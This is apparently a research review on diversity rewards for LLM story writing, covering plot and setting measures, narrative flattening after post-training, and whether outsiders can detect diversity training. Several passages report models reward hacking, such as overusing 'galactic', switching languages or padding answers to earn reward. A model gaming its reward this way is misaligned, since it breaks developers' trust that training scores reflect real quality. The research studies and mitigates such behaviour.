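The reward in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* can treat two stories as completely different even if both move from grief to hope. A language model sorts each story into one of nine genres, three styles (descriptive, action-focused or dialogue-heavy) and three tones (humorous, somber or neutral), and the reward also compares named entities. Tone means the overall mood, so a sad story and a funny story count as different even if they share that arc. If two such stories were the whole group and the model put them in different genres, each could earn the maximum diversity reward of 1.

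The quality part of that reward includes a check that the story is complete, which might even favour endings that resolve everything. But varying the genre could also vary the plot, since horror stories and romances tend to end differently. The paper reports that the embedding distance between stories rose too, although the reward didn't include it.

Readers who compared plot summaries for Chung and colleagues usually found the diversity-trained model's stories more varied than its twin's, which is weak evidence that diversity training can also change plots. This doesn't contradict the workshop paper, because quite different plots can follow the same emotional arc. DQO's stories give new names and careers to retired people looking back, so they are closer to the Delft and Port Okoro pair.

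### Measures that respond to settings more than plots

Researchers can try to measure the shape of a story directly. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) locates five turning points in each story and compares their positions in the text. If they come at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of one story and at 15%, 30%, 45%, 80% and 95% of another, every gap is 5 points and the distance is 0.05. This measures pacing, so the distance between Bibi's story and Hendrik's would grow if she found the note earlier, even if nothing else changed. The paper also compares curves of arousal, or emotional intensity, but a story that peaks in terror and one that peaks in joy can have similar curves.

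*GENIE* (2026) compares the content of stories instead. For each writing prompt, a language model writes about 17 questions on average, about topics such as the conflict, setting and point of view. Another model answers them for every story and rates how much the answers differ from those for a reference population of 3,404 stories by 21 models. Each story gets separate novelty scores for six features: agent (the characters), perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style.

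To test the measure, the researchers had a language model edit 100 stories one feature at a time and paraphrase them without changing the content. The table shows how many standard deviations each kind of edit moved several measures of novelty. The Creativity Index measures how rare a text's word sequences are, and the compression ratio measures repeated wording.

| Measure | New plot | New setting | Paraphrase |
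|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE (score for the edited feature) | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Embedding distance | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Creativity Index | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| Compression ratio | 0.01 | 1.08 | 1.25 |

Changing a story's setting changed the embedding distance nearly four times as much as changing its plot did. If the same holds within a group of answers, a model trained on embedding distance would gain far more reward by moving a story to a lunar colony than by changing its plot. This could explain why stories vary in their surface details but follow the same plot, even if the quality reward favours no particular plot.

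The NoveltyBench classifier responded more to a paraphrase than to a new plot. Its developers designed it for short answers, so a high count of distinct stories may be a poor measure of how much their plots differ. Embedding distance performs better than the table suggests. Its scores vary little from story to story, so small changes look large when expressed in standard deviations, and the effect of paraphrasing was negligible in the paper's own test.

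*GENIE* has weaknesses too. Editing a plot often changed other parts of the story, so *GENIE*'s response to a new plot is partly due to those changes. When the researchers edited the characters or the style, the score for a different feature changed the most.

They also used the measure to test four remedies that need no training, such as asking for a story unlike the previous one or mixing a base model's word choices with those of its post-trained version. The remedies raised plot novelty by at most 0.02, compared with 0.05 for a deliberate plot edit. They did not test diversity-trained models. Scoring one alongside a counterpart trained only for quality would test directly for the mismatch, which should show up as higher scores for setting and characters with little change in plot.

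### What ordinary post-training flattens

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, measured which layers of a story narrow when training includes no deliberate diversity reward. They took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from a series of writing workshops and 100 from a public website, and cut each one off at four points. The base 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and the versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning then continued the stories. The researchers compared five continuations per cut from each version with the human author's own text.

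The table gives the results for *The New Yorker*. Unevenness of topic is the standard deviation of the distances between successive sentences' embeddings, divided by the average distance. It is high when a story stays on one subject and then jumps to another.

| Measure | Human authors | Base model | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
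| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variance of style across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

The post-trained model's steps between topics were slightly larger on average than the human authors', but varied less in size. The emotions in its stories became muted, and its style hardly changed with the story it was continuing. A measure of how much style differed between the three collections was as much as 0.61 for the human texts, but at most 0.01 for the model's.

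One model will naturally vary less in style than thousands of authors, so comparing continuations of the same opening is fairer. Across the model's five continuations of each opening, variance in style fell to about 40% of the base model's. This comparison is also imperfect, because the base model received only the story, while the others also received an instruction to continue it.

The fall below human levels of emotion may be partly specific to OLMo. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together account for 41% of sentences in *New Yorker* stories. In three other model families, the share fell from 55–68% in the base models to 33–39% after post-training, much closer to the human figure than OLMo's roughly 20%.

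The base model put conflict in more than twice as many sentences as the human authors did, and its style varied six times as much. A diversity reward that restored both levels would make stories more melodramatic than human ones and, in some respects, more varied. The emotion figures don't capture the order of emotions within a story, so they don't measure the emotional arc that the workshop paper examined. For example, a story could match the human share of conflict but have all of it in the middle.

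D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, came closer to measuring whole plots. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, along with human stories of 200 to 300 words, and had ten models write two stories for each prompt. A judge read three stories for the same prompt and decided which of two had a narrative closer to the third's.

For most of the larger models, a story was more similar to the same model's second story than to a story from a different source 80% to 90% of the time. This rate would be about 50% if a model's two stories were no more alike than stories from different sources. For human stories, where the second story was by another person, the rate was only 30.8%, so a human story usually resembled a model's more than another human's. To compare the stories, GPT-5 reduced each one to its themes, actions and outcomes, and an embedding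 model then measured how similar these were. This method agreed with human judges 82% of the time, while pairs of human judges agreed with each other 86% of the time.

Among three versions of a smaller OLMo model, the one saved after supervised fine-tuning repeated its narratives least. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 made that version noticeably less repetitive but hardly affected the versions saved after DPO and after reinforcement learning. Showing models all the earlier stories and asking for one as different as possible reduced repetition only a little.

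D K and Hatzel didn't test diversity training, but their results make plot a useful place to look for its effects. If a diversity-trained model varied its plots much more than its twin, sampling temperature would be an unlikely explanation.

### How a slight preference could spread

According to the workshop paper's preliminary diagnosis, preference data contain implicit signals, which training exploits and amplifies. For example, people comparing stories might slightly favour hopeful endings without being asked to. A reward model could learn this preference, and the language model could then learn to end nearly every story hopefully.

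A diversity reward that ignores endings does little to stop a model from drifting towards hopeful ones, and this drift can continue even after the model has learned to vary everything the reward covers. Suppose four stories have different names and settings, so each earns the full diversity reward. The reward model gives three of them 0.70 and the fourth, which ends hopefully, 0.72. The equal diversity rewards cancel, so the difference of 0.02 determines the whole update, just as a tiny diversity bonus does when all the answers are equally good. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which DARLING omits, the push would be much weaker but in the same direction.

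Training on preferences alone can amplify a quirk this far. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write stories, using a reward model trained on human preferences, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. By the end, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward model's score kept rising, while the score on a separate creative-writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8.

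In a second experiment, on counselling conversations, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, a simple case of a collapsed opening. Neither experiment used a diversity reward, so they support the claim that training amplifies hidden preferences, but not the claim that diversity training fails to stop it.

Baldo and colleagues reduced such habits by having a second language model look for suspicious patterns every five steps and write penalties for them. This second model examined two answers to each of 16 prompts, so it could find habits that recurred across prompts, whereas most diversity rewards compare only answers to the same prompt. With the penalties, the story model's benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. A repeated word such as "galactic" is easy to describe in a penalty, but a shared emotional arc would be harder to find because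 it isn't tied to any particular word.

Words that are common in models' stories can be rare in the stories they were trained on. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models using five requests such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%. One of the four models, OLMo 3, has public training data, and only about 3.9% of the stories in its post-training data contained any of the 11 words.

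The share mentioning lighthouses rose across the stages of training, from 3.0% in the demonstrations to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. This fits the idea that preferences amplified a minor pattern. However, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers in the preference pairs. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, the pairs contain no preference for lighthouses, and something else must have amplified the pattern.

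The diagnosis for emotional arcs needs a similar check. Researchers could write two versions of a story that differ only in their arcs and see which one the reward model scores higher. Both versions should go through the same amount of editing, which rules out comparing an edited story with its original. In the *GENIE* experiments, a reward model trained on story preferences scored edited stories lower whatever the change, and a paraphrase lowered the score more than a new plot did.

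### Novel phrases that don't fit

Another possible signature of diversity rewards is forced novelty, meaning unusual text that makes little sense. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied how often rare wording has this problem. They paid 26 professional writers to read 50 passages from *New Yorker* fiction and 50 passages on the same subjects by two OLMo models. The writers judged whether selected expressions made sense on their own, made sense in context and seemed novel. An expression counted as creative if it met all three conditions.

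The researchers measured how rare each expression's word sequences, or n-grams, were in the trillions of words on which the models had trained. Rarer expressions were more likely to be creative, but the link was weak. About 91% of the judgements of the rarest quarter did not count them as creative. That figure is high partly because the writers found only 7% of all expressions novel.

In the human passages, rarer expressions fitted their context as well as common ones, but in the models' passages they fitted less often. For each standard deviation increase in rarity, the odds that an expression fitted fell by about 16% for the older model and about 38% for the newer, larger one. One reader objected to the newer model's "each word spoken a thread in the slow weaving of trust" as a mixed metaphor.

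Saakyan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, with five passages each. The odds of an expression being creative were about half as high for each model as for humans. Rarer expressions again tended to fit less well, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

The study didn't test a diversity reward, but it shows that the rare phrases these models already write are more likely to be out of place. A reward for rare wording would favour those phrases. DivPO's "perspicacious" and "inscrutable" may be early signs of this, though they appeared in word lists, where there was no context to fit. To find out whether training causes forced novelty, researchers could repeat the close reading with a diversity-trained model and its twin. If the reward is responsible, the diversity-trained model should write more rare expressions that don't fit, and perhaps fit should decline more steeply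 as rarity increases.

A quality reward might filter such phrases out. Saakyan and colleagues found that existing reward models for writing gave higher scores to passages whose expressions fitted their context. But language models were much worse at finding individual phrases that didn't fit than at finding novel ones. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the writers, GPT-5 scored about 41 for novel expressions and 13.5 for ill-fitting ones, compared with about 10 and 2 for random guesses. If a quality gate relied on a judge like this, a model could be rewarded for the originality of a phrase such as GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which the writers judged out of place.

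## Whether an outsider could tell that a model was trained for diversity

A search of preprints found no study that tested whether a classifier can tell models trained with a diversity reward, or their texts, from those trained without one, though the search may have missed some. The closest studies identify which model wrote a text, look for traces of post-training in general, or try to infer a model's reward from its outputs. Much of this work assumes more access than an ordinary outsider has. An outsider can prompt the model and read its answers, but can't see its weights, its training records or a version trained only for quality.

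### Recognising a model by its answers

A single response is often enough to tell models apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat models and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a response. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. A similar classifier separated the base and instruction-tuned versions of a Qwen model with 96.8% accuracy, so post-training as a whole is easy to detect. But a diversity-trained model differs far less from an otherwise identical model trained without the diversity reward, and similar models are harder to separate. With four sizes of the same Qwen model, accuracy fell to 59.8%, against 25% for guessing.

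Sun and colleagues also tried to detect the sampling temperature. Given one response from a small Llama model, their classifier picked the right temperature out of five only 37.9% of the time. Temperature mostly changes how often each answer appears, which is hard to infer from one answer. A diversity reward that only made those frequencies more even would probably be just as hard to detect from single answers. A classifier that did succeed on single answers would probably be detecting something more specific, such as padding or overused words.

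Asking many short questions reveals more about how often a model gives each answer. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) gave 94 models 96 requests such as "Name a smell", eight times each, and then matched new answers to the model most likely to have given them. With 40 one-word answers, the method identified the right model 92.5% of the time, against 1.1% by chance. Uncommon answers improved accuracy substantially. On a subset of the questions, counting only matches with each model's favourite answers was right 76% of the time, compared with 92% for the full method. The method can only recognise models whose answers have already been collected, so it might show that a model has changed, but not why.

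In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models questions in four languages, including requests for a random city and a coin flip. The most common answer typically made up 71% of a model's answers to a question. This gives an outsider a rough idea of what is normal, even without an otherwise identical model trained without the diversity reward. A model whose most common answer took a much smaller share on nearly every question would stand out, though it might just have had less preference training.

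An outsider could also try to identify the starting model and compare the two, but heavy post-training can hide which model it was. Bruckner found that an Nvidia model built on Llama 3.3 gave answers closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. *AttnDiff* (2026) instead compares models by their attention patterns, which barely change under PPO or DPO. Models descended from Llama 2 had a similarity of at least 0.9992, where 1 is a perfect match. This method could help someone with access to a model's internals find its starting model, but it can't reveal which reward was used, because preference training hardly changes the patterns.

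### What training does to unrelated choices

Training for one skill can change a model's choices on unrelated questions. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to write better code, then asked it to choose between pairs of ordinary words, such as "jacket" and "tie", in contexts unrelated to code. They picked questions on which the original model was within two percentage points of a 50–50 split, so that even a slight change could flip the answer.

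A fresh copy of the original model, trained on 5,664 of the coding model's one-word answers, solved 51.2% of the problems on a programming test, up from 43.3% for the original. A control copy, trained on the same questions and words but with many of the answers attached to different questions, solved 45.9%. The 5.3-point difference between the two copies must come from which word the coding model gave for which question. A larger test used five separately trained coding models, and the gain was positive in all 15 runs.

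If learning to code changes such choices, a diversity reward probably does too. But the experiment did not test a diversity reward, and it measured what a copy could learn from the answers, not whether anyone could tell from them how the model was trained. It also relied on the original model to find the evenly split questions and to make the copy. The transfer failed when the teacher came from an incompatible starting model.

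An outsider who did know the starting model could adapt the method by training several versions of that model under different rewards, asking them all the same evenly split questions, and checking which version's choices best match the suspect model's. This would work only if the reward affects the choices more than chance differences between training runs do.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) show in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* how much related models can help. They had two model families write very short stories at each stage of training, then measured how surprising each story was to other models. Surprise is the average of $-\log p$ over the story's tokens, where $p$ is the probability the reading model gave each token. The outside reader was the base model of the other family. The family measure is the surprise of the family's final model minus that of its base model, so a negative number means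 that training made the stories more familiar.

| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2, outside reader | OLMo-2, family measure | Zephyr, outside reader | Zephyr, family measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | +0.43 | – | +0.24 |
| Demonstrations | −9.2% | −0.12 | −24.9% | −0.14 |
| DPO | −7.0% | −0.57 | −24.0% | −0.33 |

The stories became more predictable to the outside reader after training on demonstrations. DPO made no further difference to that, but the family measure kept falling. Models predict their own writing easily, which exaggerates some of these gaps, but that can't explain the drop from −0.12 to −0.57 in OLMo-2 because neither of the two models that read those stories had written them. An outsider without the related models would therefore have missed most of the effect of preference training. Even with them, an outsider could tell that a stage of training had changed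 the stories but couldn't identify the reward responsible.

### Reading probabilities, collapse and rewards

Some traces are easier to see in a model's probabilities than in its text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that the entropy of next-token probabilities was three to four times lower when post-trained models read their own writing than when they read other text. The base version of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model showed no gap between its own text and other models' text. The gap appeared after training on demonstrations, but only in the assistant's part of a conversation. DPO extended it to other text, and reinforcement learning widened it further. The pattern therefore gives some evidence of the stage of training, but G. and Lindsey didn't vary the reward.

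They also sampled 50 answers from a model to each of several vague requests, such as one to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. The post-trained model's topics were much more concentrated than the base model's. This suggests a more specific test for diversity training. A model that had learned to vary its choices should be uncertain when it picks the food and confident afterwards, whereas raising the temperature spreads the probabilities throughout the answer. If the model had instead learned to vary the remarks around the food, the uncertainty should appear there. An outsider would need token probabilities to run this test, and many commercial services return only text.

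An outsider can also look for signs of collapse using only a model's text. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) sampled several solutions to each of a set of mathematics and logic problems. They counted the edits needed to turn one solution into another, focusing on the most similar solutions. Problems that had been used in reinforcement learning tended to have more repetitive solutions. Given one of these problems and one unseen problem, the method correctly picked the one used in training 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. For the four publicly released models, the unseen problems came largely from competitions, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the result. In four better-controlled tests, the average was 68%.

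A successful diversity reward should weaken this clue, but so would leaving a problem out of training. An outsider who found varied solutions couldn't tell which had happened.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward itself. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats an RLHF-trained model's outputs as expert demonstrations and searches for a reward function that would explain them. A diversity reward is difficult to recover this way if the method scores each answer separately. Suppose the reward favours whichever of two cities is rarer at the time, and training changes the model's split between them from 97% and 3% to 50% each. The odds of the second city rise about 32-fold, which makes it look as if the reward strongly favoured that city.

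Repeating the analysis on many prompts could reveal diversity training, because the inferred reward would always favour answers that were rare before training. But an analyst could mistake a higher temperature for a diversity reward, since it also makes rare answers more common.

### Tokyo with and without a twin

A small calculation shows how much a twin helps. Suppose a quality-only model recommends Tokyo 97% of the time and its diversity-trained counterpart recommends it 1% of the time. The chances that ten answers never mention Tokyo are

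$$0.03^{10} \approx 6 \times 10^{-16} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$$

The first model would omit Tokyo about once in 1.7 quadrillion sets of ten answers, and the second would omit it in nine sets out of ten. Even if the true figure were 92% rather than the estimated 97%, the first model would omit Tokyo only once in about 93 billion sets. Anyone who knows both models' frequencies can tell them apart almost immediately.

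Without the twin, the outsider doesn't know that this model would otherwise have said Tokyo. It might have favoured Paris or Lisbon. Suppose that 5% of models had a diversity reward, that 90% of those omit Tokyo from ten answers, and that 60% of ordinary models do too because they have other favourites. Then the chance that a model which omits Tokyo had a diversity reward is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.60} \approx 7\%$$

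The ten answers raised the probability only from 5% to 7%. Twenty unrelated questions that each gave the same weak evidence would raise it above 99% if the answers were independent. But they wouldn't be independent, because a model with unusual training data may avoid the common favourites on many questions at once.

It is better to measure something that doesn't depend on the model's favourite answer, such as the effective number of different answers. An outsider can compare this number across models, but many things besides a diversity reward can raise it.

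An outsider could also test the model on questions whose answers have known correct frequencies. When Arabi and colleagues trained a model with an entropy bonus and no reference to the correct proportions, it became worse at sampling from most kinds of stated distribution. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap, its typical error beyond what chance would produce rose from 0.48 to 0.66. Unusually large errors on such questions might therefore point to a reward for diversity alone. But the model was already poor at this before training, so the outsider would need to know how large the errors of ordinary models are. A diversity reward that includes the correct proportions would also make the errors smaller.

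### False positives

Language mixing is an unreliable sign that a model was trained for diversity. Several models in diversity experiments switched languages to earn more reward, but Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) saw something similar without a diversity reward. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, they trained a Qwen model to write stories and had a judge model score each one against a fixed list of criteria. Some of the stories contained stray non-English tokens, which Motwani and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. In their printed example, a stray fragment interrupts the opening sentence.

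The model was also becoming less varied, as its entropy fell to 73% of the initial value and it repeated word sequences more often. Language mixing alone is therefore weak evidence that a model was trained for diversity, and when variety is also falling, a flawed quality reward is a more plausible explanation.

High variety doesn't prove that a model was trained for diversity either. In their own method, Motwani and colleagues introduced the criteria one at a time and had the judge compare stories in pairs. The resulting model kept 93% of its initial entropy and repeated itself less than it had before training, again without a diversity reward. One of the criteria was fresh ideas and unique imagery. A quality reward like this could encourage forced novelty within each story without rewarding differences between stories.

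Hidden instructions could also make a model's answers more varied. When Parikh sent the question "What is today's date?" to several models, the service billed 12 input tokens for GPT-4o and 1,247 for Grok 4.7, which suggests that someone had added a long text before the question. Most of the text was identical from call to call, but Parikh could not read it or tell whether the developer or the intermediary service had added it. If such a text included an instruction to vary answers, an outsider could easily mistake the result for an effect of training.

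Billing won't always reveal these additions. Five models could give the date although their bills covered little more than the question. Even short, ordinary instructions change a model's answers. Identification accuracy fell by 6 to 16 points when Parikh told models to be a helpful assistant or to play a friendly assistant called Ava.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would train each of several models many times. Four models from different families, each trained with the runs below, would produce 96 trained models.

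| Training | Runs per starting model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Quality reward only, with GRPO | 3 | Twins for the reinforcement learning methods |
| Quality reward only, with DPO | 3 | Twins for the preference method |
| Quality reward plus a random bonus | 3 | Effects of noise in the reward |
| Embedding spread | 3 | Diversity reward |
| Cluster share | 3 | Diversity reward |
| Inverse frequency | 3 | Diversity reward |
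| Novelty bonus | 3 | Diversity reward |
| Preference for rare good answers | 3 | Diversity reward |

The random bonus would have the same range as a real diversity reward, but the trainer would shuffle it among the answers in each group. If it left the same traces, they would come from a noisier reward and not from rewarding difference. The runs should otherwise match. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) is a useful precedent for repeating the training, because it compares changes in models' internal activity with ordinary variation between runs. It also shows how hard matching can be, since its supervised and DPO runs used learning rates that differed by a factor of ten.

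Each model would then give 50 answers to each of 200 prompts unlike those used in training, for 960,000 answers in total. The prompts should include choices, stories, arithmetic and factual questions with one correct answer. Unrequested remarks in the factual answers would show that a habit had spread beyond the prompts where variety is useful.

An outsider could test for diversity training with two classifiers, one that takes a single answer and one that takes ten answers to the same prompt. If only the second worked, the reward's main trace would be how much the answers differ from each other. If the first also worked, the reward would have changed individual answers too.

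The most important test would use a reward and a starting model that were both absent from the classifier's training data. Researchers could train the classifier on three of the model families and four of the diversity rewards, then test it on the fourth family with the fifth reward. Success would suggest that different diversity rewards leave a shared signature. If the classifier recognised only the rewards it was trained on, each method would have its own signature, and an outsider would need examples of every method a developer might use.

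The number of models matters more than the number of answers. With three diversity-trained models and three twins, a classifier that ranks models at random will place all three diversity-trained models highest once in 20 attempts. It would do so for all four families only about once in 160,000 attempts, if the tests were independent. An outsider usually has just one model to judge, so the classifier should also classify each model separately, using a threshold the researchers fixed in advance.

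Several controls would rule out simpler explanations. The researchers could cut all answers to the same length before classifying them. They could raise the twins' temperature until their answers varied as much as those of the diversity-trained models, and give some twins a hidden instruction to offer unusual answers. The classifier should still label all the twins as models without a diversity reward. Human readers could then try the same task, since a trace that only a classifier can find would fail one of the four tests for a signature.

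A pilot study could use existing models instead of training new ones. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) compares models trained with and without a novelty bonus, using the same starting model, data, algorithm and number of training steps. The bonus rewards correct solutions to which a fixed earlier version of the model assigned a low probability. Motwani and colleagues also added the representation-based bonus of Tuyls and colleagues when training models to write stories. They report how often judges preferred the resulting stories, but their analysis of repeated wording covers only the models trained without the bonus. Comparing texts from models trained with and without the bonus in either study would show whether the models differ, but attributing the difference to the bonus would require repeated training runs.

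### Removing the trace or hiding it

Developers can penalise obvious traces before releasing a model, as MoDA's developers did with overlong answers and mixed languages. But if the model can still earn the diversity reward another way, it may develop a different habit, as the DQO model did when its developers first tried to stop its padding.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* tests one version of its reward that penalizes stories with far more or far fewer named entities than those of the ordinary instruction-tuned model. An unusual number of names would then no longer reveal the training, but the model could still earn the reward by reusing a plot with new characters.

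The model that wrote a text can often be identified even after the text's wording or format changes. When Sun and colleagues had another model rephrase or translate the responses, classifiers still identified the source over 90% of the time. Asking for plain text reduced accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%, and limiting responses to 100 words reduced it to 93.0%. But the models in these tests differ in many ways, and a single diversity reward may leave far fewer detectable differences once its most visible effect is removed.

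Researchers could check this by training each diversity method with and without the penalty. They would remove foreign words and extra endings from all the texts, train a classifier on the unpenalised models and their twins, and then test it on the penalised models. If the classifier still worked, the penalty had removed only the visible part of the signature. If it failed but a new classifier trained on penalised models succeeded, the signature had changed form. If both failed, the penalty might have removed the signature, or the experiment might have been too small to detect what was left.

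The evenly split word choices would also be worth testing, because a penalty on foreign words would not specifically push a model back from "jacket" to "tie". Finding a trace there would still require access to the starting model, and nobody reading the answers would notice it.
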